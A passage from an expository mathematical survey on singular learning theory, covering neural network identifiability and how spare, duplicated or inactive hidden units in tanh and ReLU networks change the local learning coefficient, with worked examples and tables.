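| 7 | (−2, −3) | (5, 0) | Outgoing weight of unit 2 |

No shorter route exists, because each segment must follow one of the twelve lines and getting from the start to the end requires at least seven of them. If fewer than half of the units are spare, paths still exist but may need more segments.

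### Deep tanh networks

In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel (1993) proved the first uniqueness theorem for tanh networks with several hidden layers. They assumed that all biases are nonzero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the ratios of certain weights avoid a long list of fractions. Almost all networks meet these conditions, but many irreducible ones don't, such as those with a zero bias. They asked whether weaker conditions would be enough.

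Vlačić and Bölcskei showed that two deep tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips if both networks meet two conditions. Every hidden unit must be connected to an input and to the output through nonzero weights, and no two units that receive signals from the same units may have incoming weights and biases that are equal up to sign.

This determines the fibre of an irreducible parameter, but not the rank of the Jacobian there. The Jacobian can have less than maximal rank at a parameter even if only finitely many parameters compute the same function. For example, w ↦ w³ is one-to-one, but its derivative is zero at w = 0.

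### Deep networks with activation z^k

Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) determine where the rank drops for one family of deep networks in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*. These networks have no biases, and each hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power k. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any nonzero α and dividing its outgoing weights by α^k therefore rescales the unit without changing the network's function.

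They call a hidden unit inactive if its incoming weights or its outgoing weights are all zero. It is redundant if its incoming weights are nonzero and proportional to those of another unit in the layer. These are the dead and duplicated units of this architecture. Let L be the number of weight matrices and D the largest width of any layer except the input. The paper proves two results about large k:

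- If k > 4D(D − 1) and a parameter has no inactive or redundant units, its fibre contains only its permuted and rescaled copies.
- If k > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), the Jacobian rank is below its maximum exactly at the parameters that have an inactive or redundant unit.

At a parameter without spare units, the rank is therefore at its maximum and stays the same at nearby parameters, so λ is half the rank. That makes λ half the difference between the number of weights and the number of hidden units, whatever function the network computes.

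An inactive or redundant unit also gives the fibre at least min(p, q) − 1 more dimensions than a typical fibre, where p and q are the widths of the layers before and after the unit. For example, when all the unit's outgoing weights are zero, its p incoming weights can vary freely, whereas an ordinary unit's weights can vary in only one direction, by rescaling.

The second result can fail when a neighbouring layer has width 1, because the minimum gain is then zero. For example, the only hidden unit of the network b(ax)² at (a, b) = (1, 0) is inactive because its outgoing weight is zero, but the Jacobian rank is 1, the highest this network can have. This contradicts Kohn and colleagues' claim that the case where every hidden layer has width 1 is straightforward and needs no condition on k. The problem does not arise if every layer, including the input and output, has at least two units.

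### Why the power has to be large

With a small k, units can cancel even though none of them is dead or duplicated. The following network squares its inputs at each hidden unit, so k = 2, and has two inputs s and t. The first hidden layer computes s², t² and (s + t)². From these, the second layer can form s² − t², 2st and s² + t², which it then squares. With outgoing weights 1, 1 and −1, the output is

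(s² − t²)² + (2st)² − (s² + t²)² = 0.

So this network computes the same function as one with all its weights at zero, although it has no inactive or redundant unit.

Such coincidences are impossible for large powers. Newman and Slater proved that the k-th powers of n nonzero, pairwise non-proportional polynomials are linearly independent when k > n(n − 2). The case n = 3 is a polynomial version of Fermat's last theorem. Newman and Slater's theorem implies the result about fibres, because if that result failed, two networks with the same output would give a linear relation between such powers.

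The result about the rank needs a stronger tool, Mason's theorem. This polynomial counterpart of the abc conjecture limits how many repeated factors polynomials can have if they add up to zero. If a small change of the weights leaves the output unchanged to first order, it gives a linear relation among the polynomials p_i^k and p_i^(k−1)·h_i, where p_i is the input to unit i of the last hidden layer and h_i is the first-order change in that input. Kohn and colleagues apply the theorem to this relation to show that for large k each h_i that affects the output is a multiple of p_i. They then work back through the layers to show that the weights can change only by rescaling.

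The powers required are far larger than any used in practice. With layers of width ten, the result about fibres requires k to exceed 360, and the result about the rank requires k to exceed 810 with one hidden layer and 72,900 with two. These conditions are sufficient, so the conclusions may hold for much smaller powers, but the squaring example shows that some lower limit is necessary.

### Other activations

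Much recent work aims to replace single-power activations with general polynomial ones. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, conjectured that almost every polynomial of high enough degree turns distinct nonconstant polynomials into linearly independent ones. They showed that a weaker form of the conjecture would determine which parameters have only permuted copies in their fibre. Chang and Hendi (2026) proved the weaker form two months later, in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*.

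They conclude that for almost every activation polynomial of degree at least 10D² − 9D + 4 with no constant term, a parameter's fibre contains only its permuted copies exactly when no unit is inactive or redundant. Here D is the largest layer width, counting the input but not the output. When D is 10, the degree must be at least 914, whatever the network's depth. The theorem does not determine where the Jacobian rank drops, which the paper on powers lists as an open question for general polynomials.

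The architecture also affects which parameters compute the same function. A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, which ties every unit to a particular coordinate. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, prove that this removes even the permutation symmetries. For almost every activation polynomial of degree five or more, a typical parameter of their networks is the only one that computes its function.

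One reason for studying polynomials is that they can approximate any continuous activation, so results for almost all polynomials might carry over to other activations. But an approximation need not preserve exact relations between units. The activation swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) satisfies swish(z) − swish(−z) = z, and therefore

2·swish(x) − 2·swish(−x) − swish(2x) + swish(−2x) = 0.

These four units have incoming weights 1, −1, 2 and −2. None is dead and no two have equal incoming weights, yet their contributions to the output cancel. The same identity holds for GELU. Sussmann's list of reducible cases is therefore complete for tanh but not for smooth activations such as swish and GELU, and a proof for almost all polynomials can't settle the question for these two. ReLU also satisfies the identity, and Vlačić and Bölcskei show that deep ReLU networks can also output zero in ways that no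 relation between units in a single layer explains.

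## How can a spare hidden unit change the coefficient without changing the output?

A hidden unit can be spare because its outgoing weight is zero, because its incoming weights are zero, or because it copies another unit. The network's output is the same in each case, but the cases differ in how many weights must keep a particular value and how fast the output changes when those weights move. Both differences affect the local learning coefficient.

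The networks here have one hidden layer of tanh units, N inputs, one output and no biases. The inputs are assumed to be bounded, with positive density around the origin. This makes functions such as tanh(b·x) and the individual inputs x_j linearly independent, so an error that is a linear combination of them is small only if every coefficient is small. Below, K "behaves like" an expression if the two stay within constant factors of each other near the parameter, which is enough to determine λ and m.

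### One unit that computes zero

Let the network be a single unit with output v·tanh(u·x), where u is the vector of its N incoming weights, and let the true function be zero. The unit is nearly linear when its incoming weights are small, as in the one-input case a·tanh(bx), so K behaves like v²|u|², where |u| is the length of u.

- Where v = 0 and u is not zero, K behaves like v², so λ = 1/2.
- Where u = 0 and v is not zero, K behaves like |u|², a sum of N squares, so λ = N/2.
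- Where both are zero, K is a product of two factors with no variable in common. The λ of such a product is the smaller of the factors' values, and the multiplicities add if the two are equal. So λ = 1/2, with m = 2 for one input and m = 1 for more.

With ten inputs, λ is 1/2 when the unit's outgoing weight is zero, because only that weight has to stay at zero to keep the output unchanged. It is 5 when the incoming weights are zero, because all ten have to stay at zero.

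A different activation can reverse this order. If the unit computes v·(u·x)^r instead, K behaves like v²|u|^(2r). Around u = 0, the low-loss region is a ball with radius proportional to ε^(1/(2r)) and volume proportional to ε^(N/(2r)), so λ = N/(2r). At v = 0, λ is still 1/2, so zero incoming weights give the lower λ whenever r is greater than N. With two inputs and a cubic activation, for example, the values are 1/3 and 1/2. Graziani gives the case N = 1, where λ is 1/(2r) for the zero function and 1/2 for every other function the unit can compute.

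### Two units for a function that needs one

Now let the true function be a·tanh(b·x), with a and b both nonzero, and fit it with two units. The needed unit has N + 1 weights. If its outgoing weight changes by α and its incoming weights by β, the output changes to first order by

α·tanh(b·x) + a(β·x)·tanh′(b·x).

These are N + 1 independent terms, so the needed unit contributes (N + 1)/2 to λ. The rest depends on the spare unit.

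If the spare unit has outgoing weight 0 and incoming weights c, where c is not 0, b or −b, then changing its outgoing weight to v adds v·tanh(c·x) to the output. K behaves like α² + |β|² + v², which has N + 2 squares, so λ = 1 + N/2.

If the spare unit has a nonzero outgoing weight q, changing its incoming weights from 0 to u adds about q(u·x) to the output. K then behaves like α² + |β|² + |u|², a sum of 2N + 1 squares, so λ = 1/2 + N.

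In the **duplicate** case, both units have incoming weights b, and their outgoing weights p and q are both nonzero, with p + q = a.

1. Move the outgoing weights to p′ and q′ and the incoming weights to b + s and b + t. Expanding both units around b·x gives the error

   (p′ + q′ − a)·tanh(b·x) + ((p′s + q′t)·x)·tanh′(b·x) + ½[p′(s·x)² + q′(t·x)²]·tanh″(b·x) + …

2. Use the new coordinates A = p′ + q′ − a, B = p′s + q′t and D = t − s, and keep q′ as the last one. This change is smooth and has a smooth inverse, because p′ + q′ stays close to a, which is not zero.

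3. In these coordinates the square bracket equals

   (B·x)²/(p′ + q′) + (p′q′/(p′ + q′))·(D·x)².

4. The terms of higher order that contain B are negligible beside the first-order term in B. The difference D has no first-order term, so its largest effect on the error is proportional to |D|². Squaring the error shows that K behaves like A² + |B|² + |D|⁴. The coordinate q′ has dropped out, since shifting outgoing weight between exact copies changes nothing.

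5. The region |D|⁴ < ε is a ball in N dimensions with radius ε^(1/4), so it contributes N/4. By the addition rule, λ = 1/2 + N/2 + N/4 = 1/2 + 3N/4.

The multiplicity is 1 in all three cases.

| Spare unit | What it adds to λ | λ | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight | 1/2 | 1 + N/2 | 3/2 | 2 | 5/2 |
| Duplicate, both outgoing weights nonzero | N/4 | 1/2 + 3N/4 | 5/4 | 2 | 11/4 |
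| Zero incoming weights | N/2 | 1/2 + N | 3/2 | 5/2 | 7/2 |

With one input, the duplicate is the most degenerate of the three. Making the tolerance ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the low-loss volume by a factor of about 100,000 around the duplicate and about a million around the other two. With three or more inputs, the zero outgoing weight is the most degenerate, because it is a single condition, while a duplicate has to match N incoming weights. With two inputs, these two cases tie at λ = 2. No symmetry connects them, because the Jacobian rank is 4 at the zero outgoing weight and 3 at the duplicate.

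A hidden unit's bias acts as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so a duplicate unit must match N + 1 weights instead of N and adds (N + 1)/4 to the coefficient. A unit with zero outgoing weight still adds 1/2. A unit with zero incoming weights still adds N/2 if the network has an output bias, which can offset the unit's constant output. With one input, all three kinds of spare unit add 1/2, so λ = 5/2 in every case.

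### The fourth-order term

The duplicate has a lower λ than its number of conditions suggests because changing the two copies' incoming weights by equal and opposite amounts doesn't change the output to first order. Consider 2·tanh(3x), computed by two units with outgoing weight 1 and incoming weight 3. Raising both incoming weights to 3.1 increases the output at x = 0.3 by 0.029. Raising one to 3.1 and lowering the other to 2.9 decreases it by only 0.0006, because the first-order effects cancel and only the effect of tanh's curvature remains. Halving the step roughly halves the first change and quarters the second. Since K is an average of squared errors, a second-order effect on the output becomes a fourth-order term in K.

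The two-coin mixture that Kurumadani analysed in 2024 works the same way. Its first-order coordinate is the average of the two coins' biases, weighted by how often the mixture uses each coin. That average corresponds to B, the incoming weights weighted by the outgoing ones, and the mixing weight corresponds to q′.

For the mixture's loss, which behaves like u² + v⁴, Kurumadani finds the exponent by changing coordinates instead of using the addition rule. Substituting u = v²u′ turns the loss into v⁴(u′² + 1) and the area element du dv into v² du′ dv. Near v = 0, the region v⁴ < ε has an area proportional to ε^((2+1)/4), so the exponent is 3/4. Other substitutions are needed to cover the whole neighbourhood, but they give 3/4 or 1, so λ, the smallest exponent, is 3/4.

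The same calculation shows how misleading the original coordinates can be. For two parameters, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* starts from a graphical rule:

1. Plot the pair of exponents of each term of K as a point in the plane.
2. Take the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of them.
3. Find the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal enters this region. Then λ = 1/δ, provided that the polynomial formed by the terms along each edge has no root of multiplicity greater than δ.

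For a duplicate with one input and fixed outgoing weights, the lowest-order terms of K in s and t are proportional to (ps + qt)². Their exponents lie on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), which the diagonal meets at δ = 1. The rule does not apply in these coordinates, because (ps + qt)² has a root of multiplicity 2, which is greater than δ. Using it anyway would wrongly give λ = 1. In the coordinates B and D, the line runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4), so δ = 4/3 and the rule gives the correct value, λ = 3/4. The total outgoing weight A adds the remaining 1/2.

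The duplicate's coefficient also equals the upper bound (d + r)/4 if d excludes the one free direction, which shifts outgoing weight between the copies without changing the output. The network has 2N + 2 weights, so d = 2N + 1, and with r = N + 1 the bound is 1/2 + 3N/4. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) proves that (d + r)/4 is exact, with multiplicity 1, when the directions with no first-order effect have independent second-order effects.

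### Where two cases meet

A spare unit satisfies two of the conditions at once if its outgoing and incoming weights are all zero. K then behaves like α² + |β|² + v²|u|², which is the single-unit loss from above plus the N + 1 squared terms from the needed unit.

At the other meeting point, the spare unit is a copy whose outgoing weight q′ is zero. The coordinates A, B and D still work there because they only require the two outgoing weights to have a nonzero sum. When q′ = 0, the output does not depend on the copy's incoming weights, so every term that involves only D has a factor of q′. K therefore behaves like A² + |B|² + q′²|D|⁴, and the last term contributes the smaller of 1/2 and N/4 to the coefficient.

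| Spare unit | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | λ = 3/2, m = 2 | λ = 2, m = 1 | λ = 5/2, m = 1 |
| Copy with zero outgoing weight | λ = 5/4, m = 1 | λ = 2, m = 2 | λ = 5/2, m = 1 |

At each meeting point, λ is the smaller of its values on the two sets that meet there. If the values are equal, λ stays the same and the multiplicity rises to 2. Moving away from a meeting point can therefore raise λ without changing the function. With three inputs, shifting a little of the original unit's outgoing weight to the copy raises λ from 5/2 to 11/4. With one input, that shift doesn't change λ, but changing the copy's incoming weight while its outgoing weight is zero raises λ from 5/4 to 3/2.

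### Several spare units

*Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2008) proves that λ adds over clusters of hidden units. Units belong to the same cluster if their incoming weights agree up to sign, and units with zero incoming weights form their own cluster. Suppose a network with one input has four hidden units but needs only one. One spare unit copies the needed unit, and together they contribute 5/4. Another has zero incoming weight and contributes 1/2. The last has zero outgoing weight and an incoming weight that no other unit shares, and it also contributes 1/2, so λ = 5/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 9/4.

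Spare units can also cancel each other. Let two of them have the same incoming weights c, different from those of every other unit, and outgoing weights q and −q. If the sum of their outgoing weights becomes A and the difference between their incoming weights becomes D, the output changes by about

A·tanh(c·x) ± q(D·x)·tanh′(c·x).

In the cancelling pair, the difference D between the incoming weights has a first-order effect on the output. Moving both incoming weights together does not change the output, so it cannot offset the effect of D. The pair therefore adds (N + 1)/2 to λ, where N is the number of inputs, while two units with zero outgoing weights and unrelated incoming weights add 1. The two arrangements have the same λ when N = 1, and the cancelling pair has the higher λ when N is larger.

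For tanh networks with one input and one output, Aoyagi's formula gives a cluster of H units around a needed one the value

1/2 + (k(k + 1) + 2H)/(4(k + 1)),

where k is the largest whole number with k(k + 1) ≤ 2H. A needed unit on its own gets 1, half its number of weights, and a duplicated pair gets 5/4. A single spare unit in a cluster of its own gets 1/2, so the formula reproduces the N = 1 column of the first table.

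Aoyagi's formula does not contain the outgoing weights, so it cannot be correct at every parameter for larger clusters. Suppose there are four copies of the needed unit, all with positive outgoing weights. The second-order error is proportional to a weighted sum of squares of the differences between their incoming weights, so it is zero only if all the differences are zero. K then behaves like A² + B² + |D|⁴, where D contains three differences, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 3/4 = 7/4. Aoyagi's formula gives 5/3, which is correct when three of the copies have zero outgoing weights.

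### Kurumadani's budget rule

Networks with many spare units soon become too complicated to treat case by case. The 2026 paper by Kurumadani therefore derives an upper bound on λ at two parameters that compute the same function:

- P1: every spare unit has all its weights at zero.
- P2: every spare unit has zero outgoing weights and the incoming weight of one needed unit. This case covers networks with one input.

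The upper bound on 2λ is the number of weights of the needed units plus a count of independent terms in the expansion of the output error. Terms are counted in order of increasing degree in the spare units' incoming weights. Counting stops when the degrees of the counted terms add up to the number of those incoming weights, or when the number of counted terms reaches the number of the spare units' outgoing weights, whichever happens first. A fraction of a term can be counted, and it adds the same fraction of the term's degree to the total.

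For a tanh network with one input and one output, the error at P1 contains the sums v₁u₁^k + v₂u₂^k + … over the spare units, each multiplying x^k. The expansion of tanh around zero has only odd powers, so there is one sum for each of k = 1, 3, 5 and so on. At P2, the expansion is around the needed unit's incoming weight, where every order can appear. Adjusting that weight can cancel the first-order term, as it does for B above, which leaves one sum for each of k = 2, 3, 4 and so on.

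A rough calculation of volume explains why a budget appears at all. Suppose there are S spare units, each with one incoming weight.

1. Let all S incoming weights have size about ρ. Such weights occupy a volume of about ρ^S.
2. An item with price k then equals ρ^k times some combination of the outgoing weights. To keep K below ε, this combination must be smaller than about √ε/ρ^k, which is a restriction only if ρ^k is larger than √ε.
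3. Write ρ = ε^(t/2). The low-loss volume at this size is about ε to the power ½[St + Σ max(0, 1 − kt)], where the sum runs over the prices of the S cheapest items.
4. The largest volume comes from the t that makes the square bracket smallest. By the duality theorem of linear programming, this smallest value is exactly the number of items that a budget of S can buy.

Restricting the incoming weights to smaller values reduces the volume, but it also loosens the restrictions on the outgoing weights. The argument requires the incoming weights to differ enough for the combinations in step 2 to be independent. It may leave out some low-loss volume elsewhere, so it gives only an upper bound on λ.

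Kurumadani's worked example has four tanh units, of which one is needed. At P1, a budget of 3 covers the item at price 1 and two thirds of the item at price 3, for a total of 5/3 items. So 2λ ≤ 2 + 5/3, which gives λ ≤ 11/6. At P2, the same budget covers the item at price 2 and one third of the item at price 3, for a total of 4/3 items. So 2λ ≤ 2 + 4/3, which gives λ ≤ 5/3.

| Spare units (one unit needed) | Items at P1 | Bound on λ at P1 | Items at P2 | Bound on λ at P2 |
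|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| 3 | 5/3 | 11/6 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| 8 | 14/5 | 12/5 | 11/4 | 19/8 |
| 9 | 3 | 5/2 | 3 | 5/2 |
| 10 | 22/7 | 18/7 | 16/5 | 13/5 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 89/7 | 103/14 ≈ 7.36 |

Kurumadani finds that the P2 bound is no larger than the P1 bound exactly when there are at most nine spare units. The first n items require n² spare units in total at P1 and n(n + 3)/2 at P2, and both totals are 9 when n = 3. The first item requires one unit at P1 and two at P2, but each further item requires two more units than the last at P1 and only one more at P2. A large number of spare units therefore covers fewer items at P1.

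The threshold depends on the activation and the number of outputs. For swish, whose terms at P1 have orders 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, the threshold is 17 with one output. For e^x − 1 there is no threshold, because P1 has a term of every positive whole-number order and P2 never has the lower coefficient. A tanh network with M ≥ 3 outputs has a threshold of M + 3.

The last row of the table shows how widely λ can vary for one function. The network has one needed unit and 100 spare units, with 202 weights in total. If the spare units have zero outgoing weights and unrelated, nonzero incoming weights, each adds 1/2 to λ, and λ = 51. If they are copies of the needed unit and all the outgoing weights are positive, each adds 1/4, and λ = 26. At P2, λ is at most 7.36, and at P1 it is at most 6.

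### Where the bounds are exact

Kurumadani proves that the bound is exact if the relevant terms are independent for every nonzero choice of the spare units' incoming weights. One spare unit with one input meets this condition. When the condition holds, the multiplicity m is 2 if the budget runs out just as the shopper has bought every item wanted at some price, and 1 otherwise. For a single spare unit, this gives m = 2 at P1 and m = 1 at P2, matching the direct calculation above.

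With two or more spare units, some of their incoming weights can coincide, and the theorem gives only a bound. But for tanh networks with one input, the smaller of the two bounds equals the learning coefficient that Aoyagi found in 2009. No perfect fit has an LLC below the learning coefficient, so with one output, the P2 bound must be exact for up to nine spare units and the P1 bound for nine or more. *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (2019) gives an exact formula that agrees with the P1 bound for fewer than nine spare units as well. It also gives the multiplicity at P1 with one output, which is 2 when the number of spare units is a perfect square and 1 otherwise.

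The bound can be too high when there are two or more inputs. Kurumadani's example is a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs that computes zero. The bound at the origin is d²/2, but the exact coefficient is 3d²/8 for even d and (3d² + 1)/8 for odd d. For d = 2, the bound is 2 and the coefficient is 3/2.

The bound can also exceed the exact value in tanh networks. One example has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and the true function is again zero. The spare units have four incoming and four outgoing weights, and four items are available at 1 each, so the rule gives λ ≤ 2 at the origin. The exact value from the 2019 formula is 5/3. The independence condition fails here when the two units' incoming weight vectors are parallel, and the low-loss volume that the bound leaves out lies around such parameters.

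## What is different in ReLU networks?

A ReLU unit outputs σ(z) = max(0, z), which is flat below zero and has a kink at zero. When a unit is on its flat part, small changes to its weights don't affect its output, so a spare unit can add nothing to the local learning coefficient λ. Because of the kink, the excess loss K may have no power series. Watanabe's theorem then no longer guarantees the volume law, and λ has to be obtained directly from the volume of low-loss parameters.

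### A loss without a power series

Consider a model with one parameter s and output σ(x + s) + σ(x − s). The true function is 2σ(x), which the model computes at s = 0, and the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. For small s the two functions differ only where |x| < |s|, and the difference there is |s| − |x|. Averaging half its square gives

K = |s|³/6.

The region K < ε has width proportional to ε^(1/3), so λ = 1/3. An analytic loss in one parameter cannot have this value, because its leading term is an even power of s, which gives λ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

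This example also breaks the upper bound λ ≤ (d + r)/4, which would be 1/4 here. The proof of that bound uses analyticity to rule out a cubic term such as |s|³.

The lower bound λ ≥ r/2, where r is the rank of the Hessian, is more robust because it only needs K to have continuous second derivatives near the point. If we fix the coordinates in which K is flat to second order, K rises at least quadratically in the other r coordinates. Each such slice of the low-loss region therefore has volume at most a constant times ε^(r/2).

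At some parameters of a ReLU network, even the second derivatives do not exist. Muta and Imaizumi, whose proof of the lower bound assumes an analytic loss, tested the bound on networks with three inputs and one output. They compared five parameters that all compute the zero function. In the last hidden layer, between zero and four units had zero incoming weights, and the rest had zero outgoing weights. With GELU, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues was roughly at most twice the estimated LLC, but with ReLU the results did not clearly support the bound.

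That failure is weak evidence about the bound itself. If a unit has zero incoming weights and no bias, its pre-activation is zero for every input. ReLU has a kink at zero, so some second derivatives of the loss do not exist at those parameters, and the computed Hessian depends on the slope the software assigns to ReLU at zero.

For a finite set of inputs, the ReLU kink matters only at parameters where some input puts a unit exactly at the kink. Near any other parameter, small changes to the weights switch no unit on or off, so the output is locally a polynomial in the weights. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that networks with piecewise analytic activations are analytic at almost all parameters. But the set of parameters that fit a function exactly usually has zero volume, so this result may not cover them.

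### Units that are off

Suppose the inputs are bounded and the weighted sum entering a hidden unit, including its bias, is below some negative number −δ for every input. A small enough change to the weights cannot raise this sum to zero, so the unit stays off. K therefore does not depend on the unit's incoming or outgoing weights under such changes, and the unit adds 0 to λ.

A unit that is on for some inputs but has zero weights to all M outputs adds M/2 to the local learning coefficient, or 1/2 for each of these weights, as in a tanh network. This assumes that changes in other units cannot offset its effect. With ten outputs, such a unit adds 5, while a unit that is off for all inputs adds nothing, although neither affects the network's output.

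A ReLU unit can add nothing to λ even without a margin keeping its pre-activation below zero. In *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) compare two parameters of the network σ(ax + b), (a, b) = (0, −1) and (0, 0), which both give the zero function. No symmetry can take one parameter to the other, because every neighbourhood of (0, 0) contains networks with positive output near x = 0, while a small enough neighbourhood of (0, −1) contains none. Yet if the inputs lie between −1 and 1, λ = 0 at both, because the low-loss area does not shrink to zero around either one. The loss is zero throughout a small disc around (0, −1), and in the quarter of a disc around (0, 0) where b ≤ −|a|.

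With Gaussian inputs, the volume law itself fails at (0, −1). A nearby unit switches on only for inputs beyond a distance of about 1/|a|, where the Gaussian density is extremely small. The area with K < ε turns out to be proportional to

1/√(log 1/ε).

This shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, so λ is still 0. But the volume law would require m − 1 = −1/2, and m has to be a whole number.

Because some spare units add nothing, a ReLU network can grow without raising its learning coefficient. For the tanh network with one needed unit, 100 spare units raise the lowest coefficient from 1 to 6. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove an upper bound for deep ReLU networks that does not grow with the number of spare units or layers when the inputs are bounded. They avoid power series by choosing one region of good parameters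 and measuring its volume:

1. The needed weights stay within about 1/√n of their true values, where n is the number of data points.
2. Spare units have negative weights and biases, which keep them off. These weights can vary over ranges that do not depend on n.
3. Surplus layers have positive weights and biases where they carry the signal. The signal is never negative, so it passes through linearly, and the last layer can undo the change.

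Throughout this region, K is at most a constant divided by n, and only the needed weights and biases have ranges that shrink as n grows. The region's volume is therefore at least a constant times n^(−λ), where λ is half the number of those weights and biases.

If the true function needs ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, it has 61 weights and biases, and the bound is 30.5. The bound stays at 30.5 if the model has 95 spare hidden units. But if the inputs are unbounded, a negative bias may not keep a first-layer unit off for every input. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead require the unit's outgoing weights to shrink, so each spare unit adds half the number of needed units in the next layer to the bound. The 95 spare units then raise it to 78. This bound can be far too high, since with Gaussian inputs a unit with incoming weights near 0 and bias near −1 adds nothing to the exponent. The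 bound of 30.5 is not exact either, because each of the five needed units can be rescaled. Removing these five directions lowers it to 28.

### Aoyagi's formula and duplicated units

Kurumadani's upper bounds for networks with spare units assume an analytic activation, which ReLU is not. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for the learning coefficients of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The method divides the inputs into regions according to which units are on. Within each region the network is linear, so the known coefficients of linear networks apply.

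The formula first drops units that stay off for every input, even after small weight changes. In one of Aoyagi's examples, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are nonnegative, so the hidden unit σ(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) never switches on. The formula then divides the remaining units into groups and adds the coefficients of the corresponding linear networks. Multiplicities combine as in the addition rule. A single needed unit with N inputs, a bias and M outputs contributes (N + M)/2, half the number of its weights that remain after accounting for rescaling. In the example above, five needed units contribute 27.5 and an output bias adds 1/2, for a total of 28.

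The formula does not account for inputs that switch regions when a kink moves. This omission makes no difference for a single needed unit. Moving its kink by B changes the output by about B wherever the unit is on, which adds a term of order B² to K. The inputs that switch regions add only a term of order |B|³.

For duplicated units, the cubic term can matter. Let the true function be σ(x), with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, and fit it with two units that are both on for positive x. Write their sum as

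α₁σ(x − t₁) + α₂σ(x − t₂),

where α is a unit's slope, the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and t is the position of its kink. At the duplicated pair, t₁ = t₂ = 0, both slopes are nonzero, and they add up to 1.

1. To the right of both kinks, the error is the straight line Ax − B, with A = α₁ + α₂ − 1 and B = α₁t₁ + α₂t₂. This contributes A² + B² to K.
2. Even if A = B = 0, the sum is wrong around the two kinks when they are apart. With D = t₂ − t₁, the error has a height proportional to |D| over a stretch whose length is also proportional to |D|, which contributes |D|³.
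3. So K behaves like A² + B² + |D|³, and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3.

Aoyagi's formula gives 1 if the two copies form one group, and 2 if each forms its own group. The value 1 is correct if there are no inputs near x = 0, because D then has no effect on K.

| Spare unit in a network for σ(x) | What it adds to λ | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Off with a margin on all inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Duplicate, both slopes nonzero | 1/3 | 4/3 |
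| On for some inputs, zero outgoing weight | 1/2 | 3/2 |

In a tanh network with one input and biases, a duplicate unit and a unit with zero outgoing weight each add 1/2 to the local learning coefficient. In a ReLU network they add different amounts, and both add more than a unit that is off.

### Two networks for σ(x + 1)

Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension of a ReLU network as the largest Jacobian rank over all finite sets of inputs at which the output depends smoothly on the weights. Because each hidden unit can be rescaled, the functional dimension is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units.

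The functional dimension can be far lower than the limit set by rescaling. In a network with one unit in every layer, each possible function is constant or has two or three straight pieces, so four numbers are enough to describe it. With 50 layers, such a network has 100 weights and biases. Rescaling alone would allow a functional dimension of 51, but the actual dimension never exceeds 4.

Functional dimension can also differ between parameters that compute the same function. Grigsby and colleagues use a network with one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on the output:

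σ(e·σ(ax + b) + f·σ(cx + d) + g).

These two parameters both compute σ(x + 1):

- P: σ(σ(x) − σ(−x) + 1), with functional dimension at least 4.
- Q: σ(σ(x + 1) − σ(−x − 2)), with functional dimension exactly 2.

The paper does not compute LLCs, but they follow from the volume law. Assume that the inputs are uniform between −3 and 3.

Near P, the sum inside the output ReLU follows one straight line to the right of x = 0 and another to the left. Small changes to the weights can vary the two slopes and two intercepts independently, so K behaves like a sum of four squares and λ = 2. The other three directions leave the function unchanged. Two are rescalings, and the third moves both kinks to s while raising the output bias by s, which has no effect because σ(x − s) − σ(s − x) + 1 + s = x + 1.

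Near Q, one unit produces the rising part of the function. The other is on only for x below about −2, where it makes the sum negative, and the output ReLU turns that into zero. Small changes of this unit's weights therefore do not affect the output while g ≤ 0. Only the slope of the rising part and the position of its kink matter, and these contribute two squares. If g is positive, the network outputs g between about −2 and −1, where it should output zero. K thus behaves like

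A² + B² + σ(g)²,

where A and B are the errors in the slope and the kink position. The half of the neighbourhood with g ≤ 0 contains a low-loss volume proportional to ε, and the other half only one proportional to ε^(3/2). The larger volume determines the exponent, so λ = 1.

Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the low-loss volume by a factor of about 100 million around P but only about 10,000 around Q. At both points, λ is half the number of independent parameter changes that affect the function to first order. But the fibre has an edge at Q, because decreasing g leaves the function unchanged while increasing it does not. An analytic loss could not be zero on one side of such an edge and positive on the other.

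### One extra symmetry in shallow networks

At P, two kinked units combine into a straight line because σ(x) − σ(−x) = x. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, classifies the parameter changes that preserve the function of a network with one hidden layer and no output ReLU. Besides immediate cases such as permuting, rescaling, merging and removing units, the paper proves that there is only one other class of these symmetries, which the same identity generates.

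The paper gives a pair of parameters for a network with two inputs and three hidden units:

- σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6
- σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

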